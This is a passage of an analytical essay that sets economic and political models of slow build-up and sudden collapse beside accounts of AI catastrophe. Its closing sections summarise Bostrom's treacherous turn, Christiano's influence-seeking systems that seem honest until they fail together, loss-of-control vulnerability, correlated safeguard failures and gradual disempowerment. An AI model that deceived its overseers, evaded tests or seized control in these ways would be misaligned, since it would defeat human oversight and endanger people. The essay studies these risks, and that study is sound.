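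Now suppose each speculator has a slightly different estimate of the economy's strength. Those who think it hopelessly weak will bet against the currency whatever the others do. A speculator with a slightly higher estimate realises that many of the others may have lower ones, so she expects them to bet and does the same. Someone slightly more optimistic then reasons the same way about her. Similar reasoning, starting from the most optimistic speculators, persuades others not to bet. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold of economic strength, below which speculators break the peg.

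We can work out the threshold with a simple example. The peg is 100 and a bet costs 5. A speculator whose estimate is exactly at the threshold can't tell whether most of the others have seen better or worse ones, so for her every possible turnout is equally likely. If half of the speculators have to bet for the peg to break, she sees a 50% chance of winning, and it is worth paying 5 only if the currency would fall by at least 10. In Morris and Shin's notation,

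f(θ*) = e* − 2t

where θ* is the economy's strength at the threshold, f(θ*) is what the currency would be worth there without the peg, e* is the peg and t is the fee. They present this as the general result when private estimates are almost exact. But the chance is 50% only if breaking the peg takes half of the speculators, as the economist Frank Heinemann pointed out in a later comment. If a fifth of them are enough, her chance of winning is 80%, and she bets if the currency would fall by more than 6.25. If it takes four-fifths, the currency would have to fall by more than 25. Countries facing speculators with more money are therefore easier to attack.

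When private estimates are very close together and the economy is already near the threshold, a slight weakening can take the number of attackers from almost none to almost all. News can also trigger an attack without changing anyone's view of the economy. Morris and Shin say that a "grain of doubt" about what other people believe can be enough. They suggest that the rumours of trouble in Chiapas may have worked this way in Mexico, because investors who were not worried themselves could no longer be sure that others were calm.

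If so, a prominent public announcement should help, because everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. Morris and Shin believe that the American rescue of Mexico worked more because it was so public than because of its size. That is hard to check, since the rescue was also very large.

### Borrowing limits that bind only sometimes

The run models depend on what people expect each other to do. Enrique Mendoza's *Sudden Stops, Financial Crises, and Leverage* (2010) models a sudden collapse that doesn't depend on those expectations. In it, lenders accept assets such as property as security and limit loans to a fraction of the assets' value. Most of the time borrowers are below the limit, so it has little effect on them.

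Suppose a family owns land worth 100 and can borrow up to 60% of the land's value. In a bad year, land prices fall by 10%, so the limit falls from 60 to 54. If the family owes 50, it is still under the limit and little changes. If it owes 58, it has to repay 4 immediately, so it cuts its spending or sells assets. When thousands of families do this at once, land prices fall further. A second fall of 5% would reduce the limit to 51.3, and the family would have to repay another 2.7. Economists call this spiral a debt deflation.

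The shock was the same size in both cases, and only the amount of debt differed. In an earlier study, *Quantitative Implications of a Debt-Deflation Theory of Sudden Stops and Asset Prices*, Mendoza and Katherine Smith found that shocks of equal size had ordinary effects when the limit did not bind and very different ones when it did. Debt grows relative to income and assets in good times, so an expansion makes a collapse more likely. Collapses are still rare in Mendoza's model because borrowers know the danger and save as a precaution, but they don't save enough. As Anton Korinek and Mendoza explain in a review of these models, each borrower ignores how their own debt will affect the value of everyone else's collateral when prices fall.

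A fixed borrowing limit is a simplification. *Estimating Macroeconomic Models of Financial Crises* fits a model of this type to Mexico's experience since 1981, but replaces the fixed limit with a probability of moving from plentiful to restricted credit. That probability depends on how much borrowing capacity the economy has left. In this version, high debt makes a crisis more likely but does not determine when it starts.

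### Debt crises that take years

Fear among lenders can ruin a government gradually, without causing a run, as Guido Lorenzoni and Iván Werning show in *Slow Moving Debt Crises* (2019). Lenders who fear a default some years away demand higher interest rates now. The government can still sell its bonds, but its debt grows faster and eventually becomes large enough to justify the fear. Lorenzoni and Werning contrast this with crises in which a run by investors causes an immediate default.

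Suppose a government owes 100, pays 3% interest and has 3 a year left over after its other spending, so its debt stays at 100. If lenders become nervous and charge 7% on all of it, the debt grows to 104 after one year and 155 after ten. Nobody has refused to lend, and no single year looks disastrous. In a 2015 presentation, Lorenzoni and Werning gave Italy as a recent example. Interest rates on its bonds rose sharply, but its bond auctions still went reasonably well.

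This feedback depends on how the government borrows. If it could commit to selling a fixed number of bonds, a lower price would force it to cut spending or raise taxes. Lorenzoni and Werning assume that it can't, so in their model it sells more bonds to make up for the lower price. The danger disappears if debt is low, maturities are long enough, or the government reacts strongly enough to rising debt.

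Even without self-fulfilling fear, their model has a tipping point. Debt below it falls and stabilises, while debt above it keeps growing. The simple example has one too. At 7% interest, a government with 3 a year to spare can gradually pay off a debt of 40, which costs it 2.8 a year in interest, but not a debt of 45, which costs 3.15. If nothing else changes, a government that passes this point will eventually default, but it may not miss a payment for decades, so a slow crisis can also have a point of no return that is easy to overlook.

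### A test in 2012

In the summer of 2012, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), promised to do "whatever it takes" to save the euro. In September, the ECB announced that it was willing to buy troubled governments' bonds with no fixed limit. Spreads fell, and the ECB never bought any bonds under the programme. This was close to an experiment, because the promise didn't change the governments' finances. If lenders had been worried only about those finances, it should have done little to reassure them. An article published by the World Economic Forum (2015) used this logic to argue that part of the crisis had been a self-fulfilling panic.

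Before Draghi's promise, *Self-Fulfilling Crises in the Eurozone* (De Grauwe and Ji, 2012) had also found that much of the rise in Portuguese, Irish, Greek and Spanish spreads in 2010 and 2011 had no connection with rising debt. According to the New Statesman (2013), later work by De Grauwe and Ji showed that spreads fell most after the promise where they had risen most before it. This doesn't establish that almost all of the earlier differences between countries were due to panic, as the magazine concluded. A promise of help is worth most to the governments most likely to need it, so their spreads should have fallen furthest even if lenders had judged their finances correctly.

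Bocola and Dovis (2019), in a paper also called *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, tried to separate the two explanations by looking at how Italy borrowed. A government that fears a run should switch to longer bonds, so that less debt falls due at once. If its real problem is a weak economy, it has more reason to choose shorter bonds, which are cheaper. The average maturity of Italy's debt fell substantially during the crisis, by more than the rising cost of long-term borrowing could explain. Bocola and Dovis estimated that the fear of a run accounted for an average of only 13% of Italy's spreads between 2008 and 2012. After the ECB's announcement, spreads fell by more than the end of that fear would explain, which suggests that lenders had also begun to expect bailouts.

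Their 13% estimate is only as reliable as their account of why governments choose long or short bonds. It also covers only the self-fulfilling fear that lenders will refuse to roll over the debt. They don't address the slower kind that Lorenzoni and Werning describe, which may have been more important in Italy. So the events of 2012 are good evidence that a promise can calm lenders, but weaker evidence that Italy had been close to a sudden run.

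Earlier rescues suggest that the cause of a sudden run varies from country to country. Conesa and Kehoe point out that American intervention on 31 January 1995 was enough to end Mexico's crisis. That is what one would expect if the main problem was that lenders had stopped rolling over the debt. But when the European Union announced rescues of Greece, Ireland and Portugal, spreads on their debt rose. Lenders apparently doubted that those governments could pay even with help.

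### What each model needs for a sudden collapse

| Model | Conditions for suddenness | What would slow or prevent the collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Krugman; Flood and Garber | A continuing drain on reserves, a promise to sell them at a fixed price, and people who foresee the end and want less money when interest rates rise | Ending the deficit, or a demand for money that ignores interest rates |
| Cole and Kehoe | Debt in the crisis zone, much of it due at once, and lenders who expect each other to refuse | Longer maturities, less debt, or a credible lender of last resort |
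| Morris and Shin | An economy close to the threshold, an attack that succeeds only if enough people join it, and private estimates that are nearly the same | A higher cost of attacking, or public reassurance that everyone knows others have heard |
| Mendoza | Borrowers close to their limit, and a limit that tightens when asset prices fall | Less debt in good times, or limits that don't follow current prices |

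In three of the four models, a crisis needs a vulnerable country as well as a trigger, because the same event would do little harm to a country with less debt or a stronger economy. The exception is Krugman's basic model, where a steady drain on reserves is enough. A vicious circle can still take years to play out, as in Lorenzoni and Werning's model, where lenders keep buying the bonds and the damage builds up through interest payments. A collapse can happen within days only if people can withdraw a large amount of money or credit in that time and the government can't replace it as quickly.

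## Why can the danger stay hidden while it grows?

For years before its crisis, Greece borrowed almost as cheaply as Germany. If lenders failed to see the danger, the standard models of sudden runs can't explain why. Other researchers have suggested that checking may cost lenders more than it seems to be worth, that a long calm may make them careless, that governments may misreport what they owe, and that people may hide what they think.

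### Lenders who have no reason to look

The American financial crisis of 2008 was far larger than the losses that set it off. *Collateral Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2012) cites figures showing that, by early 2011, investors had lost only 0.17% of the principal on $1.9 trillion of top-rated bonds backed by risky mortgages, though government rescues may have kept that number down. Yet Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, testified that 12 of the 13 most important US financial institutions had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

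Gorton and Ordoñez explain this with a model in which firms borrow against land. Some plots have oil under them and the rest are worthless, but nobody can tell which without drilling. In their numerical example, a firm borrows 7 for a project that fails 40% of the time, and if it fails, the lender takes land instead. About 92% of plots are good, and drilling costs 0.35. A lender who doesn't drill loses her 7 only if the project fails and the land is also worthless. On average, drilling would therefore save her

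8% × 40% × 7 = 0.224

This is less than the cost of drilling, so she lends without looking. In general, lenders don't check as long as

(1 − p)(1 − q)K < γ

where p is the chance that the land is good, q is the chance that the project succeeds, K is the size of the loan and γ is the cost of checking. With these numbers, checking becomes worthwhile once p falls below 87.5%.

Suppose everyone starts out knowing the quality of all 100 plots. Lenders accept the 92 good ones and refuse the other eight. Each year, one plot in ten goes through a change that may leave it good or bad. Everyone knows which plots have changed, but not how they turned out. Since a changed plot still has a 92% chance of being good, lenders accept it without drilling. After 50 years, almost every plot has changed at least once, and almost all 100 firms can borrow, including those with worthless land. Output has grown,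 and no lender has made a mistake. Lenders still know that about 8% of the land is bad, but can no longer tell which plots those are.

Now a shock ruins one good plot in ten, and again nobody knows which. A plot that everyone knew to be good still has a 90% chance of being good, so lenders needn't drill there. But the chance for an unchecked plot falls from 92% to about 83%. Drilling would now save a lender 0.48, which is more than it costs, so lenders drill and turn away the firms whose land proves worthless. How many firms lose their loans depends on how long the calm has lasted:

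| When the shock comes | Firms borrowing before | Plots that lenders check | Firms borrowing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 92 | 0 | 92 |
| After 5 years | 95 | 41 | 88 |
| After 50 years | 100 | Nearly all | 83 |

The same shock has no effect at the start, but seven firms lose their loans if it hits after five years, and 17 lose theirs if it hits after 50. A smaller shock that ruined only 3% of good plots would have no effect at any time, because unchecked land would still be safe enough to accept. The collapse is sudden because checking becomes worthwhile for all the unchecked land at once. Unlike the lenders in Cole and Kehoe's model, these lenders don't have to expect each other to refuse.

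Lenders in this model check too little, because a lender who checks pays the whole cost, while later lenders also benefit from what she learns. Gorton and Ordoñez propose a subsidy for checking. But they conclude that a government acting in everyone's interest would sometimes leave the fragility in place, because more firms can borrow when lenders know less.

An outsider could have noticed that opinions about different borrowers were converging. Gorton and Ordoñez show that the spread of lenders' beliefs shrinks during a boom and jumps when a crisis makes them check the collateral. In the example, the standard deviation of those beliefs falls from 0.27 at the start to 0.02 after 50 years. Interest rates are easier to observe than beliefs, and the near-identical movement of Greek and German borrowing costs fits this pattern, though it would also fit if the two countries had become equally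 safe. A better measure is the share of collateral that nobody has checked recently, which in the example is 41% after five years and more than 99% after 50. A regulator could collect that figure without knowing whether any particular plot was good.

The model fits the 2008 crisis well, but this is weak evidence for it because Gorton and Ordoñez designed it to fit that crisis. Issuance of private mortgage-backed securities grew more than twelvefold between 1996 and 2007, and lenders then withdrew $1.2 trillion from the market for short-term loans secured by such assets.

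### Does calm make people careless?

The American economist Hyman Minsky thought that stability encourages people to take risks. After years in which almost everyone repays, lenders relax their standards and borrowers take on more debt. Minsky sorted borrowers by how they expect to pay their debts. In "hedge" finance, a borrower's income covers both the interest and the principal. In "speculative" finance, it covers only the interest, so the borrower has to roll over the principal. In "Ponzi" finance, it doesn't even cover the interest, so the borrower has to borrow more or sell something. Minsky believed that a long calm moves an economy away from hedge finance and towards Ponzi finance.

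Suppose a firm owes 100, earns 6 a year and pays 5% interest. It can continue as long as lenders renew its loans. If interest rates rise to 7%, its income no longer covers the interest, even though its business is doing as well as before. A few firms like this do little harm, but if much of the economy has gradually reached the same position, a modest rise in interest rates can cause a crisis.

Gorton and Ordoñez say their model produces a "Minsky moment", but by a different mechanism from Minsky's, which was more psychological. Lenders in their model always estimate the average risk correctly, whereas Minsky's come to underestimate it because nothing has gone wrong for a while.

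The best evidence for Minsky's view comes from countries that borrowed unusually cheaply. In *Investor Sentiment, Sovereign Debt Mispricing, and Economic Outcomes*, Al-Amine and Willems (2020) estimated what spread each country should have paid given the state of its economy. Countries whose actual spreads were below this estimate were more likely to get into economic difficulties later. Minsky would expect this if optimistic lenders had tempted governments to borrow too much. But it could also happen if lenders had stopped distinguishing between countries and charged weak ones the same as strong ones.

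Credit booms are also common before crises. Gorton and Ordoñez cite a study of 14 developed countries from 1870 to 2008, which found that growth in credit was the best single predictor of financial instability. This supports the second half of Minsky's argument, that heavy borrowing leads to trouble. It doesn't show that calm caused the borrowing, which could have come from a new technology or looser regulation. A direct test would have to compare how careful lenders are after long and short periods of calm.

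Anyone with the accounts of enough firms could count how many can't cover their interest, or couldn't if rates rose by two percentage points. The mispricing that Al-Amine and Willems measured can also be seen in advance, but only by someone with a good estimate of the right price. Monokroussos's model failed to produce one for Greece.

### Debts missing from the figures

Lenders who do check a government's finances may be relying on false figures. In the spring of 2009, the Greek government told the EU that its deficit for that year would be 3.7% of GDP. In October, the newly elected government raised the figure to 12.5%. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, put it at 13.6% the following April and at 15.4% by the end of 2010.

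Some of this increase was not concealment, because the first figure was a forecast and the recession that year reduced tax revenue. The revision for 2008 is a better measure of misreporting, because that year was already over when the government first reported a deficit of 5.0%, which the new government raised to 7.7%. Eurostat had publicly questioned Greek figures several times since 2004, so investors could have known that the numbers were unreliable, but not how far off they were.

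Greece was an extreme case of a common problem. *Hidden Debt Revelations* (Horn, Mihalyi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much debt governments had left out of their reports by comparing more than 50 past editions of the World Bank's debt statistics, which cover 146 countries and 53 years. Horn and colleagues reason that when a hidden loan comes to light, the World Bank has to correct its figures for earlier years. If one edition puts a country's debt at the end of 2008 at $10 billion and a later edition puts it at $11.5 billion, the government had failed to report $1.5 billion.

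Horn and colleagues found that governments systematically under-report their debts. The hidden part grows in boom years and tends to come out in bad times, often when the country defaults or borrows from the IMF. Creditors lose more in a debt restructuring when more of the debt had been hidden. In a newer version of the paper, they report that nearly half of all defaults over the past hundred years coincided with large upward revisions to public debt. They also estimate that unreliable data account for roughly 20% of the gap between how much debt rich and poor countries can carry.

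This method can only find debts that somebody eventually disclosed. IMF staff examine a government's books when it asks for help, so debts may come to light in crises partly because that is when people look for them. Countries that never had a crisis may have hidden just as much. We also can't tell from the figure of nearly half how many large revisions happened without a default. But the figure does show that official debt statistics are often wrong when lenders most need them.

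Before a crisis, lenders can see how a country has revised its past debt figures. If the figures have usually turned out to be 10% too low, a cautious lender can add 10% to the latest one. This corrects for habitual under-reporting, but not for a government that hides a large loan for the first time.

Danger can also stay hidden when all the figures are honest. In *Fiscal Discoveries and Yield Decouplings*, Catão, Fostel and Ranciere (2014) use a theoretical model to explain why borrowing costs in the euro area diverged so much after 2009, even though the countries' relative economic circumstances had changed much less. In the model, the countries had been on different paths all along, but investors could tell them apart only in bad times. Countries differ in how far and for how long their tax revenues fall after a shock, and investors can't observe these shocks directly.

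Suppose two governments each collect 100 a year in good times. In a recession, one government's revenue falls to 97 and recovers within a year, while the other's falls to 90 and stays there for five years. Their accounts look the same until the first bad year, so lenders charge them the same interest during a boom. An investor could check how each country's revenue behaved in earlier recessions, but that evidence becomes older and less relevant the longer the boom lasts.

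### People who hide what they think

Communist governments in Eastern Europe looked secure until 1989, when most of them fell within months. In *Now out of Never* (1991), the economist Timur Kuran argues that East Europeans had misled everyone, including themselves, by hiding how much they disliked their governments. He calls this preference falsification. A regime that most people privately hate can look invincible if each of them is afraid to be among the first to object.

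Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, had already set out a model of this choice. People gain from siding publicly with a party that many others support, and they suffer if they have to pretend. Let S be the share of people who openly oppose the government, and let x measure a person's private opinion, from 0 for full support of the government to 1 for full support of the opposition. In a simple version, she gets (1 − S) + (1 − x) from siding with the government and S + x from opposing it. She therefore joins the opposition when

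S > 1 − x

Someone whose private opinion is 0.7 joins the open opposition when more than 30% of people have joined. If the government imposes a penalty of 0.2 on its open opponents, her threshold rises to 40%. If it later drops the penalty, her threshold falls back to 30%, although her private opinion has not changed.

Suppose a country has ten people, each of whom will protest once a certain number of others are already protesting. Their thresholds are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone. Nobody joins, because everyone else needs to see at least two protesters, so the country looks stable. Then one of the two people with a threshold of 2 has a bad experience with an official, and her threshold drops to 1. She joins the first protester, so the other person with a threshold of 2 joins as well, then the person with a threshold of 3, and so on until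 everyone is protesting except the person with a threshold of 10.

Now change one number. In a neighbouring country, the third person has a threshold of 3 instead of 2, and everything else is the same:

| | Thresholds | Protesters |
|---|---|---|
| First country, before | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
| First country, after | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 9 |
| Neighbour, before | 0, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 1 |
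| Neighbour, after | 0, 1, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 | 2 |

Before the change, each country has one protester, and a visitor could not tell the countries apart. The same small event then causes a revolution in one country and adds a single protester in the other. Knowing the average threshold would not help much either, because in the first country it falls only from 4.7 to 4.6.

Real revolutions have surprised even people who had strong reasons to watch for them. Kuran reports that in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, privately told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive. Once a regime has fallen, people speak openly about grievances they used to hide, and historians can easily make the collapse look inevitable.

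### Are some surprises unavoidable?

Kuran concluded that revolutions will always surprise the world, and he defended this claim again in *The Inevitability of Future Revolutionary Surprises* (1995). His reasoning is strong on the timing of revolutions. To predict the revolution in the ten-person country, an observer would have to know almost every threshold and foresee one person's quarrel with an official. People may not know their own thresholds until they reach them.

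It is weaker when it comes to vulnerability. Anonymous surveys can reveal private opinions, and researchers conducted some in communist countries. *Now out of Never* cites surveys of people from five East European countries, published in 1983, and others by a youth research institute in Leipzig. The Czechoslovak government had its own polls, but its bulletin warned researchers not to show the results even to friends. The government had good reason to keep them secret, because a published warning can help cause the event it warns of. If people learn from a poll that most of their neighbours also want change, they may expect a larger protest and be readier to join one.

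Even a perfect opinion poll would not have distinguished between the two ten-person countries, but it would have shown that both had many hidden opponents and were less secure than they looked. In the 1980s, the sociologist Randall Collins similarly predicted from the Soviet Union's overstretched military position that it would eventually break up, though he did not know when.

Observers can also track conditions that make a regime easier to topple. *The Arab Spring* (2012), a mathematical model of how revolutions spread, supports Kuran in one respect. The regime in the model "appears stable until it isn't", and no one can work out how large a shock would topple it until such a shock occurs. But the model also implies that, under many reasonable assumptions, halving the necessary shock more than doubles the chance of a revolution in any given period. As social media spreads, the necessary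 shock gets smaller, and anyone can measure that spread.

Researchers have begun to estimate such effects from real events. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026) uses data on coup attempts and their success rates to separate the conditions that make people want to overthrow a government from those that make an attempt likely to work. This is a step towards probabilities that others can test. However, a coup by a few officers needs far less hidden support than a revolution, and Kuran's definition of a revolution excludes such coups.

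The most specific warning may come only after the collapse has begun. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), a survey of research on how people learn from each other's behaviour, describes Susanne Lohmann's study of the protests in Leipzig. In her model, a small protest that is larger than people expected reveals hidden opposition and can grow very quickly, while a large one that falls slightly short of expectations can die out. An observer who recorded expectations beforehand could watch for such surprises, but in Leipzig that would have left little time to act. About 70,000 people marched there on 9 October 1989, and the Berlin Wall opened a month later.

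## Which accounts of AI risk describe a slow build-up and a fast collapse?

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, by the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024), gives the account of AI risk that most explicitly follows the course of a debt crisis. It describes an "accumulative" catastrophe, in which smaller harms from many AI systems weaken society over the years until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse. No single system has to be very powerful or have dangerous goals. Most earlier writers had imagined a "decisive" catastrophe, in which one extremely capable system does enormous damage all at once.

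### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a hypothetical "perfect storm" in 2040. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made sensible public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use networks of them to attack power grids. Governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

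Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash and people riot, and years of disinformation make it harder to restore order. AI systems that used to make small errors make larger ones in these unfamiliar conditions, so hospitals and communication networks begin to fail. Governments are too busy with their own emergencies to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into wars. The collapse is fast because these systems depend on one another.

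This scenario has a build-up and a fast end, but very little calm. People who had lived through mass unemployment and constant cyberattacks would know they were in trouble, even if they didn't know how close collapse was. Kasirzadeh compares them to a frog in slowly heating water, which gets used to each change. Greece's lenders before 2007, by contrast, saw hardly anything wrong.

Kasirzadeh argues that a "modest perturbation" could bring down a society that is already fragile, but the trigger in this scenario, an attack on the power supply of three continents, would badly hurt a healthy one too. The scenario therefore doesn't show how much of the damage comes from the build-up.

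She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects. She answers that the modern world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread quickly, but most of the disruption passed, so it gives little reason to expect permanent damage.

### Good behaviour as a strategy

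The calm is much more convincing in an older account by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. In his scenario, AI gradually takes over driving cars and aiming weapons. There are accidents, but smarter systems have fewer of them, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer. The data support this conclusion, and the pessimists have been wrong many times. A laboratory then tests a far more capable system in a closed environment. Its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, so the researchers let it out.

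Bostrom describes such a collapse as a "treacherous turn". While a system with unwanted goals is weak, it does best by cooperating, because its makers could shut it down or change it. Once it is strong enough to defeat them, it has no more reason to cooperate, and it strikes "without warning or provocation". The system's strength builds up beforehand, and people help to increase it because its record is so good. Reaching sufficient strength triggers the attack, so no outside shock is needed. The same is true in Krugman's model of currency crises, but the AI system's makers don't have the figures to calculate the date of the attack.

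Good test results are weak evidence against this account. If a trustworthy system and a deceptive one would both pass every test, passing more tests doesn't help us tell which one we have. Tests can distinguish the two only if the deceptive system sometimes makes mistakes or can't detect when people are watching.

The turn can happen without years of deception beforehand. Bostrom imagines an AI system whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by working well and being pleasant. Then it becomes intelligent enough to realise that putting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Until then it has no hidden plan that even a perfect lie detector could find.

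The July 2026 essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* gives some evidence that AI models have not been developing in this way. When they misbehave, they tend to cheat at the task or break rules to finish it, rather than pretend to do it while secretly working on something unrelated. The author calls this "bounded misalignment" and thinks it lets people use one model to monitor another with little risk that the two will collude. Lack of ability doesn't seem to explain the pattern, since an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture in geometry with a chain of reasoning so long that its summary took up 125 pages. The author accepts that scheming could still appear in more capable models, and that it will become harder to test for.

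### Many systems failing together

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a slow failure and a fast one that might result from it. He doubted that a single system would suddenly overpower everyone.

The slow failure happens because machine learning is best at pursuing goals that people can measure. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. An AI system that tries huge numbers of strategies will find the second method if it works better. Companies and legislatures go wrong in similar ways. People correct these problems for a while, until the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning. Meanwhile, the world looks prosperous, partly because looking prosperous is easy to measure. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". It has a build-up and a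 long calm, but there may never be a day when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

The fast failure starts in training. Developers keep the systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence will perform well in order to gain it. If developers favour systems that seem honest, they may end up with systems that are good at seeming honest. Such systems could spread through companies, police forces and armies while doing useful work. Some would misbehave openly, and people would deal with them. But Christiano points out that people who are good at stopping small failures may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into doing more.

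Eventually, people rely so heavily on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. An influence-seeking system then has less reason to behave well, because it may do better after a catastrophe. Christiano expects the collapse to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. The shock puts a few systems in conditions they were not trained for. They fail, and the disruption spreads to other systems. This would be harder to clean up than an ordinary industrial accident, because people would be left with capable systems that they probably could not remove. One reader added that most armies would be automated by then, so humans might be unable to fight back.

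This account has all four parts of the pattern. It also gives two reasons why systems might fail at the same time: they suffer the same shock, and their incentives change together. The second reason resembles a run on a currency, in which each speculator gains by attacking only if enough others do. But Christiano doesn't explain how the systems would judge when to act. He also says he doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seekers.

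In a quieter version, military leaders give an order and nothing happens. They try to respond through other automated institutions, which ignore them too. The discovery is sudden, but they may have lost control long before. They could only have found out by giving an order that the systems were unwilling to follow.

### Each deployment as a roll of the dice

Stix and colleagues, of Apollo Research, separate the build-up from the trigger more clearly than anyone else. They describe a "state of vulnerability" in which an AI system has, or could get, enough capability, access and permission to cause loss of control. They compare this state to sitting on a powder keg. It may arise because competitive pressure leads people to give AI more and more responsibility, or because an AI system gets around its restrictions.

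A malfunction triggers the collapse. It may be misalignment, meaning that the system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, or a plain fault, as when older GPT models explained the word "distribute" to users who had asked about a certain nonsense string. Solving misalignment would not be enough to make the world safe, because no one can prove in advance that a system will never have a fault.

Part of this argument is true by definition, because a state of vulnerability is one in which a malfunction would cause loss of control. The uncertain part is whether society will ever give AI systems so much power that an ordinary fault could be disastrous. Stix and colleagues think it will, because the economic and military rewards are so large.

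They call loss of control "suspended" when the conditions for it are present but it has not happened. Safeguards may be holding the system back, or it may still be gathering resources, and people may not know which. The risk changes whenever the system, its permissions or its surroundings change, so they describe every deployment as "a roll of the dice". If each deployment carried a 1% chance of disaster, the chance of surviving 100 of them would be about 37%.

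Repeated AI deployments make an eventual loss of control almost certain only if safety improves too slowly. If the first deployment carried a 1% risk and each later one carried half the risk of the one before, the total risk would stay below 2% however many there were.

Stix and colleagues recommend several layers of safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025) point out that this works only if the layers don't tend to fail together. Suppose each of three safeguards misses one dangerous action in ten. If their failures are independent, all three will miss only one action in a thousand. If they share the same blind spot, all three will miss one in ten, and the second and third safeguards add nothing.

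Stix and colleagues say that loss of control, once it begins, could be quick or could develop over time, so Apollo's argument does not require a fast collapse. They expect malfunctions to escalate fastest in complex settings that leave people little time to respond, such as power grids and military operations.

### Controls that wear out before the accident

Safety engineers have long known that protections can decay while everything seems to work. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies to AI a method that the engineer Nancy Leveson developed for industries where accidents can be deadly. The method treats safety as a matter of control, which requires someone to know what a process is doing, understand how it works and be able to correct it. Controls weaken when organisations grow complacent, or when a process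 changes but its operators still think it works as it used to. Several weaknesses can go unnoticed until one event exposes them together. Leveson warns against fixing only what triggered an accident, because the underlying weaknesses will remain.

In this account, calm helps to cause the build-up, as Minsky believed it did in finance. Barrett and colleagues describe governments that relax AI rules after a period without accidents that may only have been luck. They also describe people who know they should switch a system off but won't, because a business or public service can no longer manage without it. These are plausible extrapolations from other industries rather than findings about AI. Like histories of debt crises, accident reports are also limited because they mostly cover failures.

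Some writers on existential risk use the term "disempowerment spiral" for a threat that damages people's ability to respond to it. For example, a criminal gang taking over a city frightens witnesses and bribes the police, which makes the next crime easier. HIV weakens the immune system until an otherwise minor infection can kill the patient. The critical threshold in such a spiral usually comes well before the visible end.

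Suppose a city has 100 police officers. Each year, every five corrupt officers recruit one honest colleague, and every ten honest officers get one corrupt officer replaced with an honest one. If 30 officers are corrupt, they recruit six and lose seven, so corruption slowly dies out. If 36 are corrupt, they recruit 7.2 on average and lose 6.4, so corruption grows. It grows whenever more than a third of the force is corrupt. A city that starts with 36 corrupt officers will still have an honest majority for almost seven years, but from the start it can't stop the spread without outside help. About six years after the honest majority ends, the whole force will be corrupt.

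### Decline without a collapse

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that humans could lose control of AI without a sudden jump in its capability or a coordinated betrayal. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well largely because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, and companies need workers and customers. As AI replaces human work and judgement, these institutions have less reason to look after humans, and humans have less leverage over them. Anyone who doesn't hand tasks over to AI loses out to competitors who do. The changes also reinforce each other, for example when companies use their AI profits to influence AI laws.

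Prosperity could hide people's loss of influence. Suppose people direct 90% of the spending in an economy of 100, and decades later they direct 20% in an economy of 1,000. They have 200 to spend instead of 90, so they feel richer, but they have no say over the other 800. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, which is worse, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford basic necessities.

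In this account, people lose influence gradually throughout, without any triggering event. For the loss to be permanent, they must also lose every realistic means of regaining it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats this as a separate condition and notes that dependence on AI doesn't necessarily lead to it.

### Objections to gradual disempowerment

The researcher Tom Davidson doubts that this process would disempower everyone. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, notes he calls very rough, he argues that if AI does all the work, the income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems earned wages, governments could tax those wages heavily. Most people might lose their power, but the leaders of a few governments and AI companies would keep theirs, and they could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose it. Davidson guesses that everyone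 losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument reply that ownership matters only as far as the state is willing to enforce it. They add that formal power can outlast real power. British officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has little say in how they do it. Critics of this comparison point out that kings noticed they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war over it and was executed. If humans lost control of AI in the same way, the decline would include some abrupt episodes.

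Davidson also thinks that a slow process would give people time to understand the problem and respond, with AI's help. This is hard to reconcile with Christiano's worry that people who deal well with small failures may never get a serious warning. Both could be right about different dangers. People can see wages falling as it happens, but a system that behaves well for strategic reasons gives them nothing to respond to.

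A further objection is that AI may not stay slightly misaligned long enough for a slow build-up. If it is good enough to help with alignment research, each generation should be better aligned than the last. If it isn't good enough, the problem becomes the more familiar one of AI systems seizing power. *It's 2030 and we fucked up* contains a similar argument, that misalignment will either grow or shrink as models improve because it would be a remarkable coincidence if it stayed the same.

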